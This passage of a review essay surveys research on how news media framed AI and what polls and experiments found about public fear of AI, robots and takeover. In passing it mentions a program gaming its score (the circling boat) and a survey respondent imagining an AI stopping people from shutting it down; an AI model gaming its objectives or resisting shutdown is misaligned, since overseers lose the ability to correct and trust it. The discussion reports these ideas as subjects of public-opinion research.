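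The gap between 33% and 0.4% exists partly because the researchers chose and counted articles differently. Obozintsev chose items that were mainly about AI and read each one for any sign of a science running out of control. Imbrie and colleagues included every article that mentioned AI, many of them routine financial reports, and counted only those with particular phrases. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, used their four frames more than any other outlet. Including so much business material in the total makes any fear look rare. Chuan and colleagues' 8.5% lies in between because they counted only articles that were mainly about a threat, but drew their sample from newspapers.

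The outlets in *Contending Frames* also differed in how often they used the killer robots frame. The *New York Times*, one of 325 sources, accounted for 121 of the frame's 480 uses. Killer robots made up 39% of the *Times*'s uses of the four frames, compared with 4% of PR Newswire's. Researchers who rely on the *Times* may therefore find more alarm than most American outlets printed. The *Times* supplied more than half of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample, and 37 of Obozintsev's 64 items.

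### Frankenstein in the parcel department

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, studied articles about AI and automation in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. They used software to sort 10,089 articles by topic, then read every tenth one, 1,039 in all. They marked passages that described causes, consequences, solutions and moral judgements, and grouped these into ten frames without starting from a preset list.

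Two of the ten frames concern machines gaining power over people. In the "Kasparov syndrome", machines may one day overrule people, and in "Frankenstein monster" they have already taken control. The examples given for both frames are about job losses rather than ambitious machines. The Kasparov example is technology that puts people in a parcel department out of work, and the Frankenstein example is "an algorithm or a machine that will take over jobs". The Frankenstein frame was especially prominent in articles about work. A newspaper report that a warehouse had bought sorting machines could therefore have counted toward the Frankenstein total, even though such machines have no ambitions.

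Cools and colleagues found that the most common frames overall were AI as a "helping hand", AI as a technology with shortcomings, and AI as a source of conflict. They found no frame in only 76 articles, or 7%, whereas Imbrie and colleagues found none of their four frames in more than 97% of theirs. The results are compatible because Cools and colleagues devised their frames to fit what the articles contained.

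*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups by the words they shared. The articles appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and the technology site Gizmodo between 2010 and May 2021. The largest group, "Robots in Culture", had 691 articles on subjects such as novels, art and the place of robots in society. Another group had 110 articles on AI weapons. These groups show what the articles were about, but not what they presented as the cause of any danger. A review of a film about a murderous robot could easily be in the same group as an essay arguing that robots are harmless.

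Nguyen and Hekman also searched the articles for risks connected with data: biased decisions, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information. They found at least one of these in more than half of the articles. Bias was the most common, appearing in 931 articles. They did not search for loss of control, so an article about Skynet could have been counted as mentioning no risk. The software may also have misclassified some articles. It flagged data bias in 61 of the 110 articles on weapons, more than in most other groups, possibly because one of the search terms was "discrimination", which in the laws of war means telling soldiers from civilians. Human coders who checked a sample mostly agreed with the software, so this explains at most some of the cases.

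The French sociologists Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon came closer to separating different kinds of danger by contrasting criticism of robots with criticism of algorithms. In Nguyen and Hekman's summary of their work, critical coverage centred on undesirable futures and on regulation in the present. The contrast matches the news stories of these years, which usually warned of what robots might later do of their own accord but described what algorithms had already done for a company or a court, such as giving a defendant a high risk score. Criticism of algorithms therefore mostly fits the account of the obedient machine. Criticism of robots could fit any of the three accounts, since a robot might be a weapon, a rebel or a maker of paperclips.

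### Can cheerful coverage answer the complaint about the Terminator?

The Royal Society's experts had singled out the Terminator pictures in British news. Their report also criticized exaggerated expectations as well as exaggerated fears, and the number of humanlike robots. Some people in the technology industry went further. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists complaining in private that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots".

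In 2020, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the complaint that news coverage of AI was negative. They ran Google's sentiment analysis software on news about AI from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for it. They gave the name "Terminator Syndrome" to the belief that negative news, illustrated with pictures from the film, was to blame for public concern about AI. They thought this belief could itself do harm, because scientists who expect hostility may stop talking to journalists and the public.

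Korneeva and Salge, in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, got a similar result by comparing the words in 2,543 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2020 with standard lists of positive and negative words. On average, 5.2% of an article's words were positive and 2.3% were negative, or about 41 and 18 words in an article of typical length. The balance changed little in forty years, although four-fifths of the articles dated from 2015 or later.

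These results are good evidence against the claim that the news was relentlessly hostile to AI. They are much weaker evidence against the Royal Society's complaint, which was about particular exaggerated portrayals rather than the average tone. Suppose a newspaper prints 90 articles about AI products, each scoring +0.3, and ten about killer machines, each scoring −0.5. The average is positive, at +0.22, although one article in ten is frightening. A high average could even support the part of the complaint about exaggerated expectations, because those produce positive language too.

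The Royal Society's experts had complained about pictures, but none of these researchers reported a count of them. Obozintsev found four references to the *Terminator* films in 64 items, which suggests that American text seldom mentioned the films but is weak evidence of how often British editors used *Terminator* pictures.

Word counts are particularly poor at detecting stories about machines that follow their goals too literally. The list of positive words that Korneeva and Salge used includes those beginning with "brillian", "opportun" and "improve". If an article reported that a program had found a brilliant opportunity to improve its score, the sentence would contain three positive words even though it described specification gaming. Word counts are more likely to detect stories about ambitious machines, because stories about rebellion and murder contain many words that nobody uses as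 praise.

The tone of AI coverage also needs to be compared with that of other news. Rozado, in *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines*, analysed 23 million headlines from 47 American outlets and found that they became more negative between 2000 and 2019. If the tone of AI coverage stayed level over the same years, it became more favourable relative to other news. The comparison is rough because Rozado measured headlines, while Korneeva and Salge measured whole articles in one newspaper.

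The researchers disagreed about whether the tone had stayed level. Cools and colleagues found coverage more dystopian from 1985 to the end of the 1990s and more utopian after that. Nguyen and Hekman found that it grew more critical during the 2010s, and Chuan and colleagues counted more negative articles as the total rose. Some of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Cools and colleagues included automation, which brought in more stories about lost jobs. Chuan and colleagues reported the number of negative articles, which can rise even if their share stays the same. Nguyen and Hekman gave the *New York Times* an average score slightly below zero, while Korneeva and Salge found its language mainly positive. But all four of Nguyen and Hekman's outlets averaged close to zero, so their scale probably shows which outlets were gloomier than others, not whether any was gloomy overall.

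### Beyond the *New York Times*

Most of this evidence comes from a few prestigious English-language newspapers, chosen partly because their archives are easy to search. Cools and colleagues picked their two newspapers because they could download complete archives. Korneeva and Salge acknowledge that the *New York Times* may reflect the opinions of white, educated Americans. Popular newspapers and television are nearly absent. Chuan and colleagues' collection includes 14 articles from the *New York Post*, a tabloid, over almost ten years, which looks more like a gap in the database than a lack of interest. Obozintsev had planned to include Fox News and MSNBC, but found no transcripts from either and only six segments from CNN.

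The British evidence covers a wider range of outlets. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Most articles were about industry concerns, such as new products and announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The coverage often repeated companies' own claims about what AI could do. A newspaper that takes its story from a company will usually describe a useful tool, and has little reason to ask what else the tool might do to achieve its goal.

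Brennen and Nielsen also found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and international rivalry, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. Nguyen and Hekman drew 40% of their articles from the *Guardian*, which leans left, so a sample with more right-leaning papers might have had less about bias.

British newspapers were especially hopeful about AI in medicine. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes an analysis of 90 articles on AI in health, 79 of them British and the rest mostly Canadian. Seventy-eight were positive, eight balanced and four negative. The Royal Society's experts were talking about articles on AI safety, so these counts don't contradict them.

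There is less evidence from other languages. Jing Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese discussion of AI, in the *People's Daily* online and on the messaging platform WeChat, was mostly positive. *The guarded engagement loop*, an article about why people hold back from using generative AI, summarises a large study of headlines around the world. The study found that outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively more often, in about 24% of cases, and paid less attention to innovation than outlets in poorer countries did. It covers more recent news, so it can't establish the balance before 2020, but it is another reason to suspect that the well-known English-language papers were more negative about AI than the world's press as a whole. Including tabloids might weaken that conclusion, but these samples contain hardly any.

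### What the categories reveal about motive

The table sets out what each group of researchers recorded and how much anyone can infer from it about the machine's motive.

| Study | Coverage examined | What the researchers recorded | What it implies about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986–2016; over 8,000 paragraphs | Optimism, and a list of hopes and concerns | Loss of control was rare but rising; ambitious and literal machines share a category |
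| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, 2009–2018; 399 articles | Topics, risks, benefits and how specific they were | Misuse got more specific treatment than runaway machines, whose motives probably went unexplained |
| Obozintsev | Three US newspapers and CNN, 2007–2017; 64 items | Eight science frames and references to fiction | Pandora's box mixes war, weapons and runaway machines |
| Garvey and Maskal | News from 1956 to 2018 | Positive or negative language | Nothing directly |
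| Cools and colleagues | Two US newspapers, 1985–2020; 1,039 articles read | Ten frames, from utopian to dystopian | Frankenstein and Kasparov frames mix loss of control with lost jobs |
| Korneeva and Salge | *New York Times*, 1980–2020; 2,543 articles | Share of positive and negative words | Nothing directly; literal machines may score as positive |
| Nguyen and Hekman | Four US and British outlets, 2010–2021; 3,098 articles | Groups of similar articles, and four data risks | Mostly harms by people or companies; loss of control left out |
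| Imbrie and colleagues | 325 US sources, 2012–2020; 125,567 AI articles | Four frames, found by search terms | Killer robots could be obedient, ambitious or literal |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months | Subjects, sources and political differences | Most articles dealt with industry and probably gave no motive |
| Crépel and Cardon | News about AI, robots and algorithms | Critical coverage of each | Algorithms suggest human responsibility; robots could fit any account |

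The table allows a rough upper limit on how common the two accounts were. An article about an ambitious machine, or about a literal one too powerful to stop, would normally mention people losing control. Fast and Horvitz found that idea in fewer than 3% of their paragraphs, even with a generous rule for counting. The count will have missed some literal machines, especially small ones that were easy to stop, such as OpenAI's circling boat, and any that the workers put under ethics. Still, both accounts together were probably a small part of what the *New York Times* printed about AI, though the figures don't show which was more common.

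Researchers had understandable reasons for not asking about motive. Many wanted to know whether the public would accept AI, and tone and risk seemed more relevant to that question. Motive is also hard to code. Obozintsev's two coders had trouble agreeing on whether an article described runaway science at all, and would have had more trouble deciding what was driving it. Some articles give no motive, such as those that report only that AI "could spell the end of the human race."

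The easiest way to fill the gap would be to reread material that researchers have already collected. Cools and colleagues marked 1,937 passages, including those that described causes. Fast and Horvitz's 231 mentions would take one person a few days to reread. Two coders, working separately, could record which of the three accounts, if any, each one fits. They should also look at the pictures.

### Coverage after 2020

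Chatbots brought far more coverage, and researchers had better software to analyse it, but the results on tone are still mixed. In the headline study that *The guarded engagement loop* summarises, most headlines were neutral, and more of the rest were negative than positive. Fast and Horvitz had found more positive coverage than negative. The two results are not directly comparable, because the headlines came from many countries, while Fast and Horvitz analysed paragraphs from a single newspaper. Headlines also tend to be harsher than the articles under them.

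Piper and Pearman's comparison suggests less of a change, since it found that North American articles on AI were less often negative than articles on other subjects. The language of American coverage became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, but its passages about the future focused more on opportunities. Science journalism stayed fairly positive. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* examined 40 articles from several countries, including Belgium and Italy, and judged 34 of them mainly positive or neutral. Almost all of the 40 discussed AI's effects on society, under headings such as usefulness, change, controversy and responsibility, but there was no heading for the machine's goals.

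## What surveys found the public believed

Pollsters before 2020 asked people whether they liked robots, whether machines would take jobs and whether AI threatened humanity, but hardly ever why a machine would do harm. The researchers who counted news stories left much the same gap. Each of these questions concerns a separate belief, since someone can dislike robots without expecting to lose a job to one, or expect AI to end the human race without any idea of what its goals would be.

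### Europeans and robots, 2012 to 2017

The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, put similar questions about robots to roughly 27,000 people in March 2012, late 2014 and March 2017. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that could help people "without constant guidance or instruction", for example in factory work, cleaning or disaster rescue. They then asked people whether their view of robots was very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative.

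Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 70% of respondents had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. By 2017 the survey was asking about "robots and artificial intelligence", and 61% were positive, a figure inferred from comparisons in Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). Interviewers had just described a useful helper, without suggesting that it might disobey or misunderstand, so the answers mainly show how many people would welcome such a helper.

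Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, combined the question with two statements, that robots help people and that they can do jobs too hard or dangerous for humans. This gave each person a score from 0 to 9. They also used a scale of the same length to compare how comfortable people felt about particular uses of robots.

| Average score, from 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
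| General opinion of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Having a robot's help at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Having a robot perform an operation on them | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | Not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The general score fell by about 0.4 points in five years, a modest drop, though Gnambs and Appel point out that deliberate attempts to change attitudes seldom achieve much more. Comfort with robots at work fell by twice as much, nearly all of it after 2014. But people became slightly more willing to let a robot operate on them or drive them.

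The large fall at work suggests that many Europeans were thinking about their jobs. In 2017, 74% expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, and 72% agreed that these machines steal people's jobs. Many of these people must also have viewed robots positively, because 61% of the public did.

### *Scary Robots*

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked more directly about the futures that films and newspapers describe, in an online survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. The respondents belonged to a panel that the market research firm GfK managed for the BBC, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the national population. Cave and Dihal had also worked on the Royal Society report with the complaint about pictures of the Terminator.

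Of those surveyed, 85% had heard of AI. Before defining AI, the researchers asked these people how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Of the answers, 42% were plausible descriptions, such as computers that learn or make decisions. A quarter mentioned robots. Some people expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

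Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. These numbers are far lower than one might expect from the complaints about newspapers, although people explaining AI to a friend may picture a film robot without naming it.

The researchers then gave everyone a definition of AI and eight scenarios in random order. Four were hopes, and each had a matching fear. For example, the hope that machines will do people's chores was paired with the fear that nobody will need people any more, and the hope for powerful weapons with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners. People rated each scenario from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true on another ten-point scale. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 count as excited or likely.

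| Scenario | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance | Strengthen "our military power" with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
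| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | Improve medicine until people could live for ever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

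The takeover scenario was worded, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." It concerned 45% of respondents. 30% thought it likely, fewer thought it unlikely, and over half gave a middle score or none. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents considered this scenario and three others likely, but fewer than half rated any of the four likely. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected a takeover to affect them in their lifetime.

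People were more concerned about losing their place in society than about a takeover. The scenario about replacing people worried 51% of respondents, but its wording combined jobs with friendships, so it can't show how many were worried about jobs specifically. The researchers acknowledged this wording as an oversight.

More people thought smarter weapons for "our" military were likely than thought computers would become more powerful than humans, but fewer were concerned about the weapons. The survey comes closest here to comparing the danger from machines that obey with the danger from machines that don't. The comparison is rough because the weapons might not do what the country that owns them wants, and a computer could become more powerful than humans while still obeying its owner.

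Nearly 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI developed. When the researchers asked why, many blamed companies and politicians, and one described governments as "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". Asking about influence encouraged people to talk about those in charge, but the answer shows that even someone very alarmed about AI could blame its makers.

### Americans in 2018

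Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, carried out in June 2018. More respondents supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%). They rated harm from AI among the least likely and least severe of 15 global risks over the next ten years.

Fear for jobs was more common, and it often went together with approval of the technology. In a 2017 survey for Northeastern University and Gallup, listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, yet 79% said AI had a positive effect on life. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 49% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, and 27% agreed.

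Zhang and Dafoe also came closer than the other pollsters to describing a machine that takes its instructions literally. They listed 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage, and showed each person five of them. One was that AI systems doing the jobs "they are programmed to do" could unintentionally make decisions against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". The table compares this problem with four of the others.

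| Problem | Gave it more than a 60% chance of affecting many Americans within ten years |
|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | 56% |
| Loss of jobs to automation | 48% |
| AI acting against its users' values | 46% |
| Autonomous weapons | 38% |
| AI failures that kill at least a tenth of humanity | 37% |

These figures are more useful for ranking the problems than for measuring belief. It is hard to believe that 37% of Americans seriously expected a disaster on that scale within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe noticed something similar in the ratings of 15 global risks, where the average answers implied that about eight would happen within ten years. They suggested that people might have been choosing answers near the middle of the scale.

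The item about values also didn't measure belief in the literal machine specifically. It did not mention a system finding its own unforeseen way to a goal, so someone could agree with it while thinking of an obedient computer with a badly written rule.

### Half the public, or an eighth of it

Estimates of how many people feared extinction depended heavily on the question asked. In 2017 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. Half agreed and 31% disagreed, according to AI Impacts.

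A year later Zhang and Dafoe asked people to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically useful tasks better than the typical person. Their question, published in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's survey report, was how positive or negative the machines' "overall impact" on humanity would be "in the long run". Only 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% chose "on balance bad", 21% expected neither good nor harm, 26% expected a good outcome and 18% did not know.

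American opinion may not have changed between the two polls, because one person could consistently give both answers. Someone might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity, nuclear war 3% and disease 2%. That person should agree that AI is the greatest existential threat, but may well choose "on balance good" in the second poll if they expect AI to do a great deal of good in the other 95% of cases.

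The question format probably affected the results as well. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, while a scale with a neutral midpoint lets undecided people avoid taking a side. The first poll's wording was also close to Elon Musk's much-quoted 2014 remark about "our biggest existential threat", so some people may have been agreeing with a familiar phrase. Even the 12% may overstate how many people expected extinction, since some may have had a lesser catastrophe in mind.

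Other polls gave results between these two. In a 2016 British Science Association poll, just over a third of British adults said AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. In a 2018 poll by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, 32% of Americans called AI a threat to humans and 24% said it was not. News reports could have presented the result of any of these polls as the share of the public that feared AI.

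Zhang and Dafoe randomly showed people one of three statements, that AI, robots, or AI and robots required careful management. Between 81% and 85% agreed, whichever version they saw, and the differences could have been due to chance. This makes it less likely that adding "artificial intelligence" to the Eurobarometer in 2017 caused much of the fall in approval. But hardly anyone disagrees with careful management, so the change in wording might matter more for a question on which people are more divided.

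### What people thought a machine would want

None of these surveys included a question about what a dangerous machine would be trying to do, so their results leave the same uncertainty as Robert Lee's 1963 survey. Someone who worried about computers "more powerful than us" might have imagined Skynet, a paperclip machine, or a company whose obedient computers let it dominate everyone else.

The polls about extinction also asked whether AI would harm humanity, not how. The 2018 American survey asked about some harms that people commit with AI, including surveillance and cyber attacks, and respondents considered these among the most likely and most important problems. But the survey had no question about a machine that wanted power, so nobody can say whether respondents feared that more than misuse.

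A later German survey came closer to asking about motive. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 AI researchers to rate short statements about the next ten years. One of the 71 statements was "AI considers humans as a threat", which fits Skynet but could also describe a machine that takes its instructions literally.

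The German public thought it more likely than the researchers did that AI would destroy humanity and that humans would lose control of it. This comparison does not show that most Germans expected either outcome.

### Before and after the warnings of 2014

Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings in the last quarter of 2014, when news coverage of AI was already growing. The Eurobarometer's second round of interviews took place in the same quarter, so its results divide fairly neatly into periods before and after the warnings.

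The share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell by six percentage points between 2012 and 2014 and by three between 2014 and 2017, so by this measure approval was falling faster before the warnings than after them. The average score that Gnambs and Appel calculated fell by about 0.2 points in each period. Neither measure suggests a sudden turn against robots in response to the warnings.

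Comfort with robots at work dropped sharply after 2014. Gnambs and Appel suggested that news features and documentaries about robots replacing workers might have contributed, but left this for others to test. That would be an effect of stories about jobs. Warnings about superintelligence gave people no particular reason to become less comfortable with robots in factories and more comfortable with them in operating theatres.

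This comparison cannot show that the warnings had no effect, because the Eurobarometer did not ask about extinction or loss of control. A person could have become much more afraid of superintelligence without changing their opinion of robot cleaners. To detect that change, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about extinction before and after late 2014. Monmouth University asked Americans a question about extinction in 2015, but by then the warnings were already famous.

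The timing also cannot show that coverage caused any of the decline. The Eurobarometer interviewed different people in each round, and some respondents might have grown uneasy about robots at work because their employers were buying them.

### Fear since 2020

Levels of fear have changed since these older polls, though not all in the same direction. The table gives results for questions that pollsters repeated in the same or similar words.

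| Question | Where | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about robots and AI | European Union | 61% (2017) | 62% (2024) |
| They will destroy more jobs than they create | European Union | 74% (2017) | 66% (2024) |
| They require careful management | European Union | 88% (2017) | 84% (2024) |
| AI requires careful management | United States | 83% (2018) | 91% (2023) |
| Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | United States | 44% (2015) | 55% (2023) |

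The European results for 2024, which the European Commission published in February 2025, come from interviews with 26,415 people in April and May 2024. The results in the first row are not fully comparable because the 2024 Eurobarometer asked about the use of robots and AI "in the workplace", whereas the 2017 question was more general. The Commission emphasised the support in its announcement, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). But the full report also showed that the share of people who thought recent digital technologies were good for the economy had fallen by 13 points since 2017, even as fear for jobs declined.

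Worry about human survival grew in the United States. The last row of the table compares two Monmouth polls, the second from January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. Zhang and Dafoe's 12% is probably lower than the present level of concern, although part of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

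Wording still greatly affects the answers when pollsters ask for a probability. In March 2023 the research company Public First asked Americans for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. It offered six possible answers, and the median was 1%. Three months later the research group Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%, according to AI Impacts. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

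The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published a national survey in which Americans saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in its 2022 report. The new survey also covered generative AI and hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact.

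## Tests of whether media changed attitudes

Pollsters tracking opinion about robots and AI rarely asked people what they watched or read. A few researchers did ask, and compared heavy viewers with light ones, while others ran survey experiments. Both kinds of study mostly found small effects or none. They also measured how much people feared or supported AI, which reveals little about what goals people thought a machine would have.

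### Science-fiction viewers

In May 2015, about six months after Musk's and Hawking's best-known warnings, 1,541 American adults answered the annual Chapman Survey of American Fears. Four questions covered fear of robots that act on their own decisions, robots that replace workers, AI in general, and people trusting AI to do work. Liang and Lee (2017) averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The mean score was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid", and about 26% of respondents were in the two most fearful groups.

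People who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid, with a correlation of 0.06 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone whose viewing was one standard deviation above average, well above most people's, would score only about 0.05 points higher for fear. After Liang and Lee controlled for age, sex, education, income and employment, viewing explained 0.4% of the variation in fear. Their question about viewing also covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so a fan of vampire series could score as high as a fan of the *Terminator* films.

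The films may not have caused even this weak link. People who already worry about machines may seek out stories about them, or a third factor, such as an anxious temperament, may lead people both to fear robots and to enjoy frightening films. In the survey, fear of machines had a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness, which hints at a role for temperament because there is no obvious way that films about killer robots would make people fear loneliness. But temperament would explain the link with science fiction only if anxious people also watched more of it.

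Interviewing the same people twice helps to show whether their media use or their attitudes came first. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4 and checked whether habits in March predicted changes in support. Science-fiction viewing predicted neither support in March nor any overall change later.

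People who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than people who seldom did, even after the researchers controlled for education, politics, religion and several other differences. Coverage at the time also leaned in AI's favour. Of 114 American news stories about AI from those months, 55% presented it as social progress and 33% as a danger running out of control.

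Science fiction seemed to affect support only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, predicted support was 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among regular viewers, it was 1.77 for those who often discussed technology with family and friends, and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the menacing films look implausible, while people dwelt on them in conversation. They may be right, but the figures are predictions for people at the extremes of these habits, and including all the combinations explained less than 1% more of the variation in support.

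The second interview measured support in the autumn, which cannot have caused viewing in March, but other factors could still explain the link. For example, someone who works in software may read technology news every day and also grow keener on AI after seeing it do useful things at work. The researchers did not control for people's occupations.

They also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, far more than in the British survey that asked people to explain AI to a friend. Of the 1,936 people, 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention a fictional machine but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. Films apparently shaped how they pictured AI but did not necessarily make them afraid of it.

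### The name "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons called them "killer robots", and critics accused the campaigners of scaring people with the name. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in 2013 and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. In a YouGov survey, 500 Americans answered a question in dry military language about weapons that choose their own targets. Another 500 answered a question about "lethal robots" that Carpenter had worded to suggest soldiers instead of equipment. Carpenter used a second question to compare "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots" in the same way.

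The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons whatever they were called, nearly 40% of them strongly. With 500 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the name could have swayed at most a few people in every hundred.

Carpenter's "lethal robots" question was an early attempt to change how independent a machine seemed, but it did not change the machine's motive.

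Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller experiment in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample saw the list before answering questions about autonomous weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half saw it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also again varied the name used for the weapons.

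Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further only among the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter describe this effect as strong but give no figure for it in their summary.

The reminder went to randomly chosen participants, so it probably caused the extra opposition, although dividing a sample into groups can also produce such patterns by accident. Fans were not randomly chosen, and they may have been warier of military technology before they saw any of the films. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, although people don't always know what has influenced them.

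Opinion seems to depend more on how people expect the weapons to behave. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes varied with beliefs about whether autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. These experiments are mainly about machines that make mistakes rather than machines with goals of their own.

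### Four versions of one article

Obozintsev, who had counted frames in American news, also tested the two most common ones on 176 university students in March 2018. Each student read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises people's emotions. All four began with the same introduction. One then described benefits, such as better medical treatment (the "social progress" frame), another described dangers (the "Pandora's box" frame), a third described both, and the fourth ended after the introduction.

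The students then rated their hope, enthusiasm, worry and fear, and answered questions about AI's safety and its effect on society. They also rated seven statements, including one that machines may become smart enough to control humans. The only statistically significant result was that students who had read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than Obozintsev would have expected from either frame alone. Obozintsev suggests that readers who already had the dangers in mind found an article more credible if it admitted them.

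Chance is at least as good an explanation for Obozintsev's one significant result. Obozintsev tested 12 outcomes for three effects each, one for each frame and one for the combination. At the usual threshold, 36 tests would produce about two significant results on average even if the articles had no influence.

The experiment was too small for the other 35 results to rule out an influence from the articles. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, it had a good chance of detecting only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and framing effects are often smaller. Obozintsev also did not check that the students had read the article before answering.

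The dangers in the "Pandora's box" version were that an insurer might raise the fees of customers who seemed depressed, and that an employer might reprimand staff who looked bored. In both cases the software does what its owner wants, so students who read this version did not read about a machine out of control either, even though it was supposed to be about runaway science.

Most students mentioned a threat to humanity when Obozintsev asked what AI brought to mind, whichever version they had read. One wrote "Robot apocalypse" and another named Skynet. A third feared that if AI did not perform as people hoped, it might be intelligent enough to stop them from shutting it down. That answer is fairly close to the literal machine, since it involves a capable system that disappoints people but no malice.

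### One sentence and a picture

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, run during the first round of Brewer's panel. All 1,936 people received a short definition of AI, and most also received one or two more sentences. The hopeful sentence reported a view that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". The alarming one reported a view that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity".

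People then rated how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scale for the question about a ban and averaged all three ratings into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

| Sentence added to the definition | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Hopeful | 504 | 2.59 |
| Alarming | 490 | 2.41 |
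| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The gap between the hopeful and alarming groups was 0.18 points. Individual answers varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.92, but averaging over 500 people removes most of that noise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.07 to 0.29, so the sentences probably had a small effect. Bingaman and colleagues estimated it at 0.17 standard deviations.

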